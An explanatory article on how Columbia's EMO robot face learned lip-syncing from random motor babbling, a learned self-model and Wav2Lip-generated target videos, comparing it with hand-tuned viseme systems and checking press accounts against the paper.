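# How Columbia's EMO robot face learned a model of itself

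## EMO's face and why its movements have to be learned

EMO is a robot head with a soft silicone face that learned to move its lips in time with speech. Nobody programmed the individual lip movements. The head made thousands of random faces while a camera filmed it, and neural networks learned from the recordings which motor positions produce which mouth shapes. EMO could then mouth sentences in eleven languages, and a song, as the sound played. Yuhang Hu led the work for his PhD at the Creative Machines Lab, Hod Lipson's robotics group at Columbia University in New York. *Learning realistic lip motions for humanoid face robots* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It appeared in *Science Robotics* on 14 January 2026, the same day as Columbia Engineering's announcement, *A Robot Learns to Lip Sync* (2026).

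The lips were the weak part of an earlier EMO. In 2024 the head could already return a person's smile, and *Robot, can you say ‘Cheese’?* (Evarts, 2024) reports that it predicted the smile about 840 milliseconds ahead. It was less capable at speech. Bradshaw, in *This robot can tell when you’re about to smile*, noted at the time that the lips still needed work, and quoted Hu on robots that talk mostly with the jaw: "People immediately lose interest … and it's really weird."

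How much listeners look at a speaker's mouth depends on the noise around them. Hu and colleagues cite eye-tracking work from 1998 in which the mouth drew about 50 to 55 percent of gaze time in noisy surroundings. Their abstract and the announcement generalize this to nearly half of our attention in all conversation, which looks too high. Live Science's *Creepy humanoid robot face learned to move its lips more accurately* cites a 2021 study in which people looked at their partner's face 87 percent of the time and spent only 10 to 15 percent of that time on the mouth. Even an occasional glance is enough to notice lips that stay open on an *m*. Hu and colleagues worry that such errors push a robot into the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at an almost human figure.

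### A mouth driven by linkages

The servo motors behind EMO's skin are small electric motors that turn to a commanded angle and hold it. Jointed bars called linkages carry each turn to the silicone skin. Hu's team glued magnetic connectors to the skin that snap onto four mechanical holders behind the lips, so the face comes off by hand and goes back on in the same position. This makes repairs easy, and it also sped up the design, because a soft face needs constant correction before its mouth shapes look right. The eyeballs contain color cameras, and the head has a microphone, a loudspeaker and a small computer in its base.

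Many earlier robot faces, including the lab's own Eva, moved the skin with cables. A cable can only pull, and engineers have to find its zero point, the position at which it is taut but not yet moving the skin, again whenever they change the face. EMO uses rigid bars, which can also push, so it can drive a lip forward where a cable could only release it. Rigid bars need more room, however. *Morpheus* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents another talking robot face, argues that rigid mechanisms are precise but hard to fit under the nose and cheeks. Zhang's team used cables in those regions, driven by 4 of the face's 33 motors. They used rigid mechanisms everywhere else, including the mouth, which has 16 motors and where Hu's team also chose rigid parts.

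The lip mechanism has ten degrees of freedom, or independent ways it can move. Each corner of the mouth has two, from a pair of stacked motors that can draw the corner back or push it outward. The upper lip has three, the lower lip two and the jaw one. The connectors behind the lips also move in ways that matter for speech. The upper one turns outward as it comes down. The lower one sits on a free pivot, with no motor of its own, and tips outward as the lip rises.

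EMO pouts to make a *w*, an *r* or a long *u*. Its upper lip moves down and rolls outward while the corners of its mouth push out. For the bilabials *b*, *p* and *m*, which are made by closing both lips, the upper lip comes down and the lower lip and jaw come up until they meet. For an *f* or a *v*, the lower lip tucks under the upper teeth while the upper lip stays out of the way, which is possible only because separate motors move the two lips up and down. A face with only a jaw hinge can open and close its mouth, but it cannot pout or bite its lip.

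A language has many more sounds than the lips have shapes. A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that can change a word's meaning, and English has about 37 to 41 of them, depending on the dialect. A viseme is a visible mouth shape that one or more phonemes share. For example, *b*, *p* and *m* share a viseme because they look the same from outside. Animators have worked with visemes for decades. According to CryEngine's *Phonemes and Visemes*, a guide for game developers, Disney's artists realized early on that they didn't need to draw every phoneme.

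Hu's team designed the mouth to cover 24 consonants and 16 vowels and sorted the shapes into 12 viseme classes, citing a chart named after the animator Preston Blair. The shapes include closed lips for *p*, *b* and *m*; a bitten lower lip for *f* and *v*; a pout for *w* and *r*; rounded lips for the vowels *u* and *o*; visible upper teeth for *h*, *l* and *n*; and both rows of teeth for *ch* and *j*. Photographs of the robot label its mouth shapes with phonetic symbols.

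Li, Huang and Li (2026) published a complete inventory of sound classes for another robot, a head with 14 degrees of freedom around the mouth. *Realistic Lip Motion Generation Based on 3D Dynamic Viseme and Coarticulation Modeling* sorts the sounds of Chinese into 14 classes. The sounds are written in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese, and *an* appears in two classes.

| Mouth shape | Sounds |
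|---|---|
| Closed | b, p, m |
| Lower lip bitten | f |
| Slightly spread | d, t, n, l |
| Neutral, open | g, k, h |
| Unrounded, open | j, q, x, y |
| Teeth bared | z, c, s |
| Slightly pursed | zh, ch, sh, r, er |
| Wide open | a, ua, an |
| Moderately rounded | o, uo, ou |
| Moderately spread | e, en, eng |
| Tightly spread | i, in, ing |
| Tightly rounded | w, u |
| Funneled | ü, v, ue, iu, iong |
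| Half open, rounded | ai, ei, an, ui |

The boundaries between viseme classes are partly convention. Hu's team groups *h* with *l* and *n*, while Li and colleagues group it with *g* and *k*. A teaching list for animators from ACCAD, a computing and design center at Ohio State University, has eleven groups and places *h* with *d*, *sh* and *th*. Anyone who controls a robot by visemes has to choose the groupings by hand. The 12 classes guided the design of EMO's mouth, but the neural networks that later move it receive no viseme labels.

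### Twenty-six motors or ten

Published accounts of EMO give different numbers of motors because they count different things. Columbia Engineering gives 26 for the whole face. For the 2024 head, Evarts also counts 26 actuators, and *Data and trained models for: Human-robot facial co-expression* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 26 degrees of freedom. The 2026 paper, which is about speech, counts only the ten motors in the lip mechanism, including the jaw. Subtracting ten from 26 leaves sixteen for the rest of the face, though neither the paper nor the announcement breaks the total down by region.

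Some press reports confused the two figures. Live Science, for example, reported that EMO has 26 motors with up to ten degrees of freedom each, which would give the face up to 260. A servo motor turns about one axis, so it supplies one degree of freedom.

### Why a formula is hard to write

A talking robot needs a mouth shape for each moment of speech and motor positions that produce it. Animators only have to choose the shapes, because a program can place a computer-generated lip directly. The position of EMO's lip depends on the combined effect of its motors, linkages and silicone. Hu and colleagues say this is hard to predict because motors have inertia and lag behind their commands, moving parts can collide, and the elastic skin pulls back on the motors. They do not measure these effects one by one on EMO, so measurements have to come from a different face.

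Ishihara, Wu and Asada (2018), in *Identification and Evaluation of the Face System of a Child Android Robot*, stuck 116 reflective markers on the right half of the face of Affetto, a robot child with silicone skin. They sent each of 16 actuators a command that rose from 0 to 255 and fell back again, one actuator at a time, while six motion-capture cameras tracked the markers. In a perfectly obedient face, half the command would give half the movement. In Affetto the skin barely moved at first, then moved quickly, then barely moved again. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each actuator:

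$$R(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (c - \beta)}}$$

Here *c* is the command and *R* is how far the skin has moved, as a fraction of its full movement. The number β is the command that moves the skin halfway, and α sets how steep the curve is. A steep curve makes the skin hard to control, because a tiny change in the command moves it a lot.

The curve also differed depending on whether the command was rising or falling, so the same command could produce two different faces. This effect is called hysteresis, and friction between the skin and the hard shell beneath it is one cause. Ishihara and colleagues measured the hysteresis as the gap between the two values of β, which was above 50 for all but two actuators. With a gap of exactly 50, a steepness of 0.03 and the two curves equally far from the middle of the scale, a command of 128 leaves the skin at 32 percent of its movement if the command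 has been rising and at 68 percent if it has been falling.

Turning the eyeballs up, which should not affect the skin, moved some markers by more than a millimeter. The actuators that pull the lower lip toward the center and downward moved different points of the skin in noticeably different ways, so one curve could describe their average movement but not the movement of the whole region.

With a curve in hand, one can solve it for the command. If δ is the wanted share of movement, then

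$$c = \beta - \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \frac{1 - \delta}{\delta}$$

Ishihara and colleagues tested this on planned movements at five speeds. None of the eyebrow raises, where the curve was steep, matched the plan. The lower lip's average movement was close to the plan, but individual points strayed from it. A smile that combined eyelid, cheek and jaw roughly followed the plan but lagged behind it, which the researchers attributed to hysteresis that their simple curves did not capture.

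Affetto runs on compressed air, so its numbers do not apply to EMO's electric motors. The experiment was also an easier test of the formula because the eyelid, cheek and jaw lie far apart. EMO's lip motors sit close together behind one soft mouth, and the effect of each depends on where the others are holding the skin. Measuring every combination is impractical. Ten positions for each of ten degrees of freedom make ten billion combinations, and a camera taking thirty pictures a second would need more than ten years to record them.

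*Comparison Between the Facial Flow Lines of Androids and Humans* notes that a skin's thickness and elasticity can change as it is made, so designers cannot fully know these properties in advance. A formula tuned to one sheet of silicone may therefore be wrong for its replacement, and EMO's skin is meant to be replaceable. Zhang and colleagues came to a similar view with Morpheus, writing that the face is too complex to model entirely for control purposes once skin and tendons are on.

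### Movements written by hand

Engineers have nevertheless made robots talk for years without any such model. The simplest method opens the jaw according to loudness. Strathearn and Ma, in *A Novel Speech to Mouth Articulation System for Realistic Humanoid Robots*, use it for the jaw of their robot Euclid, converting a sound reading between 0 and 10,000 into a motor angle between 0 and 180 degrees. The method needs no transcript or training data, works in any language, and reacts almost at once. But loudness is a poor guide to what the lips should do. A hummed *m*, for example, makes plenty of sound, so the jaw opens when the mouth should be shut.

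Strathearn and Ma compared eleven humanoid robots and found that a robot's jaw can match human speech much better than its lips do. They used short video clips to compare each robot's movements while talking with those of a human mouth. The jaw of the robot AI-DA matched 26 of 29 syllables, but its lips matched only 23 of 71 positions. For Junko Chihira the figures were 22 of 27 and 16 of 85. Euclid, which has separate rules for its lips, matched 52 of 60 lip positions, or 86.7 percent, against an average of about 33 percent. The samples were small, with 17 words for Euclid, and the researchers were scoring their own robot, but these limitations don't easily explain the gap between jaw and lips in the other robots.

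A better rule is based on vowels. In *Speech-driven lip motion generation for tele-operated humanoid robots*, Ishi, Liu and colleagues (2011) compute the lip opening from the first two formants, the frequencies that the shape of the vocal tract makes strongest and that distinguish one vowel from another. Their method has one number to adjust for each speaker. In a pilot experiment, people judged it more natural than methods that tracked the operator's face on video, regardless of the language. In *Evaluation of a formant-based speech-driven lip motion generation*, Ishi, Liu and colleagues (2012) added some control of lip width by stretching the corners of the mouth, which made the android Geminoid F look more natural. An animated face still scored highest, which fits the distinction between choosing a lip shape and producing it, since an animated face has no physical skin to move.

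Rules based on visemes go further and store a movement for each sound. Strathearn and Ma did this for Euclid by running words through the system, noting the signal values that each vowel or consonant produced, and writing motor positions for each range of values. The ranges for O (3,350 to 3,440) and U (3,420 to 3,530) overlap. The words "hello" and "after" each needed their own range, and the system kept getting "after" wrong. Adding more words improved accuracy up to a point, and then the system became unstable.

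Li and colleagues have the most refined version. Instead of a single pose, each of their 14 visemes is a short recorded movement of a human mouth, stored as 27 numbers that change over time. They also model coarticulation, the way neighboring sounds affect each other: in the syllable *tu*, the lips are already rounding for the *u* while the tongue makes the *t*. For a consonant followed by a vowel, the program blends the two movements,

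$$V = (1 - w)\,V_1 + w\,V_2, \qquad w = \left( \frac{1 - \cos \pi\tau}{2} \right)^{0.7}$$

where $V_1$ is the consonant's movement, $V_2$ is the vowel's, and τ runs from 0 to 1 over the syllable. The odd-looking weight *w* is there because of the motors. A consonant usually takes up less than a fifth of a syllable, too little time for a motor to finish closing the lips. With this formula the consonant's shape still has about 81 percent of the weight when a fifth of the syllable has passed, so the motor gets longer to complete its stroke.

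The program then has to turn 27 numbers into commands for 14 degrees of freedom. Li and colleagues use a table of weights to compute each motor's command as a weighted sum of the 27 numbers. Some numbers must share a motor, such as those for a smile and a sideways stretch, which both pull on the corner of the mouth. The researchers used motion capture to get a first version of the weights. Because silicone stretches nonlinearly, that version was not good enough, so they corrected the important weights by hand while watching the robot talk.

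With hand-written rules, an engineer can see why the mouth moved as it did and fix one bad sound without changing the others, and Li's program needs little computing power. Hu and colleagues object mainly to the labor. Someone has to design every movement and adjust its speed to the words around it, and the result does not improve with more data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out in *Automated Synthesis of Facial Mechanisms for Conversational Animatronic Robots* that each new facial geometry already requires extensive mechanical redesign by hand. Hand-tuning the controls for each new face adds to that work.

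So it is a little strong to say that EMO's movements "have to be learned." Li's robot shows that rules plus patient correction can drive a soft mouth with more degrees of freedom than EMO's, and Hu and colleagues did not test EMO against such a viseme system. Learning offers a way to get from mouth shapes to motor commands without anyone working out how the silicone moves.

### A toy face with two motors

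A mouth with only two motors is enough to explain the idea. Motor *a* opens the jaw and motor *b* pushes the corners forward, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A camera looks at the mouth, and a program reduces the picture to the height of the gap between the lips and the width of the mouth. Four random commands give these results:

| Jaw motor *a* | Corner motor *b* | Gap | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
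| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The motors interfere with each other. With the corners at rest, setting the jaw to 0.5 opens a gap of 0.50. With the corners pushed forward, the same jaw setting opens only 0.30, because the skin is already under tension. (The numbers follow the rules gap = *a*(1 − 0.5*b*) and width = 1 − 0.2*a* − 0.4*b*, but the toy robot has no access to these. All it has is the table.)

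Motor babbling means making random movements and recording their effects to learn from them. A motor command is the list of target positions sent to the motors at one moment, here a pair such as (0.5, 0.8). The table can be used as a forward model, which predicts the picture a given command will produce, or as an inverse model, which gives the command for a wanted picture.

Suppose we want a mouth with a gap of 0.21 and a width of 0.61. No row matches, but it lies exactly halfway between the results (0.30, 0.58) and (0.12, 0.64), so a sensible guess is the command halfway between theirs, with *a* at 0.35 and *b* at 0.8. In this toy example, the guess is exactly right. A neural network does something similar with thousands of rows and ten degrees of freedom, and it can also fit curved relationships where the skin responds unevenly.

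The robot already stores the motor command that produced each picture, and that command serves as the picture's label. In ordinary supervised learning, a person might label each picture by hand as "lips closed" or "pout". Learning from data that need no human labels is called self-supervised learning.

A self-model is a robot's learned description of how its own body looks or moves when it acts. Evarts compares it to a person's ability to imagine their own face making a certain expression. That comparison suggests a forward model, but the lab also uses "self-model" for inverse models. Hu, Chen and colleagues, for example, describe an "inverse kinematic facial self-model" in the 2024 head.

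Forward and inverse models can both produce speech. Zhang and colleagues trained a forward model for Morpheus, which predicts the face a motor command will produce. A program compares that prediction with the wanted face and adjusts the command step by step until the two match. EMO avoids this search by using an inverse model, a network that gives the command directly. However, more than one command may fit the same picture. A real mouth can close because the jaw came up or because the lower lip did, and a network that averages the two commands may produce one that does neither well.

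Other pictures can't be matched by any motor setting. The toy mouth can't get narrower than 0.4, so a width of 0.3 is useless as a target. Many pictures of human mouths would be impossible targets for EMO, because human lips differ from EMO's in shape and reach. Hu's team therefore uses pictures of EMO's own face as targets.

EMO begins with motor babbling, making random faces while a camera records each image together with its motor command. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that can compress an image and rebuild it, reduces each image to 16 numbers. For a new sentence, other software generates the voice and a target video of EMO's own face speaking, and the autoencoder compresses each frame in the same way. EMO's inverse model, a network called the facial action transformer, uses these numbers and the most recent motor commands to produce the next commands, which the motors carry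 out while the sentence plays.

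## How the robot watched itself: random movements, a camera and the mirror

During motor babbling, a computer sends EMO's face one random command after another and saves each command with a picture of the result. Hu and colleagues write the collection as

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{babble}} = \{(X_t, A_t) \mid t = 1, \dots, N\}$$

where $X_t$ is the image of the face at time *t*, $A_t$ is the motor command that goes with it, and *N* is the number of frames. They trained EMO's networks on 20,000 of these frames. None of them needed a human label.

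Hu and colleagues don't report how long the recording took. Their video seems to run at 30 frames a second, since they use a shift of 0.033 seconds to imitate frame drift in a later test. At that rate, recording 20,000 frames would take about eleven minutes. If the camera took only one picture a second, to give the face time to settle, it would take five and a half hours. Columbia Engineering mentions thousands of random expressions, which suggests a recording time between the two, with several frames for each expression.

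The pictures are probably small. Hu and colleagues published the real images and commands as an archive of about 94 megabytes, or less than five kilobytes per frame if all 20,000 are in it. For the 2024 version of EMO, the team used an Intel RealSense D435i camera and cropped the images to 480 by 320 pixels, according to the notes to *Data and trained models for*.

### How random the movements were

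Hu and colleagues describe the babbling in two ways in their 2026 paper. In one description, EMO starts without any commands suited to speech and moves at random across its degrees of freedom. In the other, it opens, closes, protrudes and retracts its lips, and combines these movements into shapes that resemble those of rounded vowels, plosives (such as *p*) and fricatives (such as *f*). They call the commands "speech-relevant random commands", which sounds contradictory.

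The descriptions are consistent if the data came in rounds. In the first round, the robot would explore freely, and later rounds would favor commands whose pictures came close to a target video of EMO speaking. Hu and colleagues refined the commands this way and found that four iterations were enough. But they don't say how many of the 20,000 frames came from each round, or whether anyone restricted the motors to promising ranges beforehand. If a person chose ranges that would make the mouth pucker, EMO learned less on its own, because that person supplied some knowledge of speech even without labeling any data.

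Before training the network that produces motor commands, the team also made a reversed copy of the 20,000 frames, giving 40,000 in total. When reversed, a recording of the mouth opening shows it closing. The copies add new sequences of movement but no new mouth shapes, and they are not quite realistic. Suppose the jaw lags one frame behind its commands. When the commands are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the camera records the jaw at 0, 0.2 and 0.4. In reverse, the commands are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, while the jaw is at 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The jaw now reaches each position before the command for it is given, which no real motor can do.

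Hysteresis causes a related problem, because a reversed film uses images of skin moving up to show skin moving down. Letting the face settle before each picture would remove the lag but not necessarily the hysteresis. Hu and colleagues measured neither effect on EMO, so it is hard to know how much the reversed frames reduced accuracy, or whether the extra variety made up for the loss.

### What a picture leaves out

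Each pair records what the face looked like and the motor positions the computer commanded. It doesn't record how far the motors actually moved, how hard they were pulling, or how tightly the silicone was stretched. It also contains no touch data, which matters most when the lips close.

Suppose the lips first touch when the jaw command is 0.10, on a scale where 0 is fully shut. They press together at 0.05 and harder at 0, but all three positions look almost the same in pictures. Training on pictures alone therefore gives a network little basis for selecting one command over the others. If it outputs 0.10, the lips only just meet, and a slight shift in the skin is enough to leave a gap during an *m*. A pressure sensor in the lip would distinguish the three commands.

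The camera also can't see the linkages, the inner surface of the lips, or the teeth when the lips cover them. Forward movement is visible from the front but easy to miss. Imagine a camera half a meter from a mouth that is 50 millimeters wide. If the lips push forward by 5 millimeters, they come 1 percent closer to the camera, and the mouth looks about half a millimeter wider. From 30 degrees to the side, the same push shifts the lips by about 2.5 millimeters across the picture, five times as much. (In practice a pout also narrows the mouth and changes the shadows around it, so a front view isn't useless.)

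This is presumably why Hu and colleagues mention a side-view camera that captured the lips' three-dimensional shape. For the same reason, they filmed the robot at about 30 degrees for their later survey of viewers. They don't explain how the side and front views each contributed to the 20,000 frames.

The pairs of commands and expressions recorded during babbling contain no sound. EMO's networks can therefore learn from them which commands produce a pout, but not which sounds need one. That information has to come from the target video.

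The pairs were also recorded with one particular skin. They should still apply if that skin is put back on after a repair, but with a new skin the robot might have to repeat its random movements.

### Twenty thousand frames for ten million combinations

Even if each of the ten lip motors had only five positions, there would be

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

combinations. With 20,000 frames, EMO could try at most 0.2 percent of them, and that assumes it never repeated a command. The reversed copies don't raise the figure. Real servo motors have many more than five positions, so the true share is much smaller still.

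Purely random commands would also spread these frames badly. Hu and colleagues say the three key motors for closing the mouth are those for the upper lip, the lower lip and the jaw. If each has to be in the right fifth of its range, one random command in 125 closes the lips, which gives 160 examples in 20,000 frames and may be enough to learn from. A pout is much rarer because it uses seven degrees of freedom, four at the corners of the mouth and three in the upper lip. Only one random command in 78,125 puts all seven in the right fifth, so 20,000 frames would contain an average of about 0.26 pouts, and EMO could finish the whole session without making the shape for *w*.

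These estimates are crude, since a passable pout may not need all seven motors to be set so exactly, but they show why it helps to choose commands with speech in mind.

The other thing that helps is the smoothness of the skin. A small change in a command usually makes a small change in the picture, so each frame is also evidence about the commands near it. The toy face with two motors shows how far this can go. Suppose the robot tries only the four extreme commands:

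| Jaw motor *a* | Corner motor *b* | Gap | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

When both motors are at 0.5, the command is equally far from all four measured commands, so we can average their results. This gives a gap of 0.375 and a width of 0.7, which are both exactly right. The same kind of averaging, with suitable weights, works for every other command, so four measurements are enough to describe the whole toy face, however finely we divide each motor's range.

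A real face is more complicated, but we can ask how complicated it could be before 20,000 frames were too few. One way to describe a smooth response is with a polynomial, a sum of terms such as *a*, *ab* and *a*²*b*, each multiplied by its own coefficient. The degree of the polynomial is the largest number of factors in any term, and a higher degree allows more bends and more complicated interactions between motors. For ten motors and degree *d*, the number of coefficients is

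$$\binom{10 + d}{d}$$

and the data have to include at least that many different commands to fix them all.

| Degree | Coefficients for each measured quantity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 66 |
| 3 | 286 |
| 5 | 3,003 |
| 7 | 19,448 |
| 8 | 43,758 |

So 20,000 frames are plenty if the gap between EMO's lips follows a polynomial of degree 3, but too few if it needs degree 8. In practice they become too few at a lower degree, because measurements are noisy and neighboring frames are nearly identical. EMO's networks don't fit polynomials, and nobody has worked out what degree its skin would need. But the table still gives a better idea of the difficulty than the ten million combinations do, because the difficulty depends on how irregular the skin's response is.

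The picture stops changing smoothly where surfaces meet. As the jaw rises, the gap between the lips shrinks steadily until they touch, and after that the picture barely changes. This abrupt change is hard to predict from frames of an open mouth. Since *b*, *p* and *m* all depend on closing the lips, the data must include many examples of lips that are closed or about to close.

Speech uses only a small part of the face's range, so the robot doesn't need to explore grimaces that no word requires. EMO's 12 viseme classes form 66 possible pairs. Even if the data had to cover the movement between the mouth shapes in every pair, there would be about 300 frames for each pair.

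Symmetry would shrink the problem further. In 2024 EMO made only symmetrical expressions while it collected data. According to the notes to *Data and trained models for*, these cover most situations and allow a smaller model. If the left and right corners of the mouth always move together, the ten degrees of freedom become eight, and 20,000 frames can cover up to 5 percent of the five-position grid instead of 0.2 percent. The 2026 paper does not mention such a restriction. It would rule out lopsided expressions such as a smirk, but these hardly matter for pronunciation.

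Hu and colleagues conclude that the dataset is already rich in speech movements. In their test, frames picked from it at random, without regard to the sentence, came closer to the target video than a jaw that opened with the loudness of the voice. They may be right, but a moving jaw with nine idle degrees of freedom is a weak baseline, and other lip data might have beaten it too.

A more direct check would measure how far each frame of a target video is from the nearest real frame. Large distances would reveal mouth shapes that EMO had never made. When refining the commands, Hu and colleagues calculate distances of this kind but don't publish them. The evidence that 20,000 frames were enough is therefore indirect, and comes from how well the finished system moves the lips.

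### A mirror or only a camera

According to Columbia Engineering, the researchers put EMO in front of a mirror, where it made random expressions like a child making faces. Hu and colleagues' paper, published the same day, does not mention a mirror. It describes a front-facing camera that filmed the lips, a side-view camera, and an RGB (ordinary color) camera that recorded the babbling, or random movements. These may not be three separate devices, since "RGB" describes only the type of camera.

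In accounts of the lab's earlier faces, the mirror was only a comparison. Evarts wrote in 2024 that the researchers put EMO in front of a camera for a few hours, and likened this to people practicing expressions in a mirror. Bradshaw's Science News article, *This robot can tell when you're about to smile — and smile back*, describes the same camera and makes the same comparison. In a Columbia Engineering photo caption, EMO's predecessor, Eva, also practices random expressions in front of a camera. The comparison could easily have come to be described as a real mirror by the time of the 2026 announcement.

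The best evidence for a real mirror comes from Hod Lipson, the head of the lab. The Debrief's *This is the Missing Link in Robotics* quotes him as saying that the AI learns by "watching humans and then watching itself in the mirror, and comparing." Lipson co-wrote the paper, so his account deserves some weight. But it is a one-sentence summary for general readers, and it reverses the order in the announcement, where the robot watches itself in the mirror before it watches humans. "Comparing" also sounds more like the later matching of real and target images than like the random movements.

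Reuters' *Columbia engineers teach robot to lip-sync by watching itself and humans* (2026) and Live Science also mention a mirror, but both closely follow the university's account, so they add little to it. The Creative Machines Lab's project page, *hello world_*, mentions a mirror only in the headline of a press article it lists.

Hu and colleagues describe the images in the public dataset as "captured by the robot", which could suggest that EMO used a mirror. The cameras in its eyeballs could not see its face without one. But researchers often use such wording for any camera connected to a robot, and a separate side-view camera would make more sense if the team was filming the face directly.

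The 20,000 frames more likely came from a camera pointed straight at the face than from one pointed at a mirror. A mirror is possible, but none of these accounts gives its position or identifies the camera pointed at it. The team's caption for Movie S1, which shows EMO making random lip movements for data collection, doesn't mention a mirror. Both versions could be true of different sessions, since the announcement is about a face with 26 motors and the paper is about the ten that move the lips.

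The learning method would work in either case, because a camera facing a mirror still produces an image for every command, and the computer can store each image with the latest command. Mirror tests of self-recognition check whether an animal recognizes its own reflection, but EMO would not have to do so for this method to work.

If EMO's face were 25 centimeters from a mirror, its reflection would appear 50 centimeters away, so its lips would take up less of the image than they would for a camera placed at the mirror. The view would also depend on the pose of the head. If EMO turned its head 30 degrees away from the mirror, its eyes would have to turn 30 degrees back to keep the reflection centered, and they would then see the face at an angle. Any eye or neck movement during babbling would shift the picture even if the lips stayed still. Eye movements wouldn't shift the view from a camera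 on a stand, though the head would have to stay still for that too.

A mirror would also swap left and right compared with a camera. When EMO pulls back the left corner of its mouth, a camera facing it records the movement on the right side of the picture, while EMO's own eyes would see it on the left side of the mirror. A network trained on reflections and then given ordinary video as its target would make EMO smirk on the wrong side. Flipping the images would fix this, but it might not be necessary, because Hu and colleagues made the target videos from the babbling footage itself, so any reversal would be present in both and cancel out.

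## How the robot gets a target: synthetic speech video and a shared image code

EMO's self-model needs a goal for each sentence. The babbling frames contain no speech, so the goal has to come from a target video of EMO's own face speaking the words.

One of the test passages ChatGPT wrote for Hu and colleagues includes the sentence "My purpose is to be efficient and helpful." To say it convincingly, EMO has to close its lips five times (once for *m*, three times for *p* and once for *b*) and tuck its lower lip under its teeth twice for *f*.

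The sentence starts as text. A text-to-speech program turns it into a synthetic voice. Wav2Lip, a program that matches mouths to sound, then takes this voice and some of the babbling footage and redraws EMO's mouth to fit the words. The whole passage has 36 words and lasts 444 frames, so this sentence takes up roughly 100 frames. Hu and colleagues write the result as

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{syn}} = \{(X'_t, Y_t) \mid t = 1, \dots, M\}$$

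where $X'_t$ is a synthetic picture of EMO's face, $Y_t$ is the piece of audio that goes with it, and *M* is the number of frames.

EMO's own networks receive the pictures but no audio, although the paper's abstract describes the robot as inferring lip movements "directly from speech audio". Working from pictures lets the team replace the synthetic voice with any recording, and for the singing demonstration they fed in a song.

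### How Wav2Lip redraws a mouth

Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues presented Wav2Lip in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need* (2020). They built it for jobs such as dubbing films and translating lectures, where the speaker's lips no longer match the sound. For each frame, the program receives a picture of the face, a copy of that picture with the lower half blanked out, and a short segment of speech. One network encodes the pictures, another encodes the speech, and a third combines the two encodings and redraws the face with a new mouth. The head stays in the same pose, so the new face fits back into the video.

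The program learns from videos in which the sound and the lips already match. It is given the upper half of a face and the speech, and has to fill in the lower half. The researchers also supply a complete frame to show whose face it is, taken from elsewhere in the video so that the program can't simply copy the right mouth.

Such a program can be trained by comparing each drawn face with the original, pixel by pixel, but the lips account for less than 4 percent of that comparison. An earlier program, LipGAN, began to change the lips only about halfway through training, after it had learned to reproduce the rest of the face. Prajwal and colleagues therefore added the "expert" of their title, a separate network that checks whether the lips match the speech.

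The expert looks at the lower half of the face in five consecutive frames and turns them into a list of numbers *v*. It turns the speech into another list, *s*, and compares the two:

$$P_{\text{sync}} = \frac{v \cdot s}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}, \qquad \text{penalty} = -\ln P_{\text{sync}}$$

The first formula measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, and the researchers treat the result as the probability that picture and sound match. Suppose *v* is (3, 4). If *s* is (4, 3), the probability is 24/25, or 0.96, and the penalty is 0.04. If *s* is (4, 0), the probability falls to 0.6 and the penalty rises to 0.51.

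Prajwal and colleagues trained the expert on real videos, then froze it. It recognized mismatched lips and speech with about 91 percent accuracy, while LipGAN's equivalent was 56 percent accurate, little better than chance. When they instead let the expert keep learning from Wav2Lip's drawings, its accuracy fell to about 74 percent. They attributed the drop to the network relying on flaws in the drawings rather than on the lips.

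Wav2Lip can work on faces that are not human. Prajwal and colleagues demonstrated it on computer-generated characters and with synthetic voices. For EMO, Wav2Lip takes the look of the silicone from the babbling footage and bases the movement on what it has learned about people.

Wav2Lip's videos match synthetic speech well, but not perfectly. Fourteen people rated the match 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.83 for original videos of people speaking. Nobody has published a similar test on a silicone robot face. Mistakes in the target video also carry over to the robot. If Wav2Lip leaves the lips slightly open on the *m* of "my", open lips become the target for EMO's networks.

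Timing is another possible weakness. People usually start shaping their lips 80 to 300 milliseconds before the sound comes out, according to research that Hu and colleagues cite. Wav2Lip's training videos run at 25 frames a second, so the expert's five frames cover 200 milliseconds. That is long enough for the shorter lead times, but not for a pout that begins 300 milliseconds early. Hu's team suggests adding a module trained on matched audio, video and motor data, partly to handle this early movement.

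### YouTube or British television

Columbia Engineering gives a different account of how EMO learned about human lips. Its announcement says that after the mirror stage, the robot learned how mouths move with different sounds by "watching hours of YouTube videos" of people talking and singing.

Hu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on real and synthetic images of EMO. They trained the facial action transformer, the network that produces the motor commands, on real images of EMO and the commands that went with them. Their paper doesn't mention YouTube or describe training any of EMO's networks on human faces. Their public dataset is consistent with this, with one archive of real robot images and commands, two of synthetic robot videos, and none of people.

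EMO's system gets its knowledge of human lips from Wav2Lip, a program that learned from television footage of people talking. Prajwal and colleagues trained it only on a collection called LRS2, using about 29 hours of video. *Deep Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2018) introduced LRS2 and lists *Dragons' Den*, *Top Gear* and *Countryfile* among its BBC sources. A sister collection, LRS3, consists of TED talks from YouTube, according to *Uncovering the Visual Contribution in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2024). Prajwal's team used LRS3 only to test Wav2Lip, along with some other YouTube clips.

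Unless Hu's team retrained Wav2Lip, which they don't report doing, EMO's mouth shapes come from people on British television. For the reference clips in their viewer survey, though, the team used a different lip-sync program, Heygem, and they don't say what it was trained on.

The researchers' public statements don't make clear whether the robot's information about human movement came from YouTube or from Wav2Lip. Lipson told Reuters that watching itself gave the robot "a sort of motor-to-face kind of model", which it could combine with information about how humans move. That description fits either source, as does his remark to The Debrief about the AI "watching humans".

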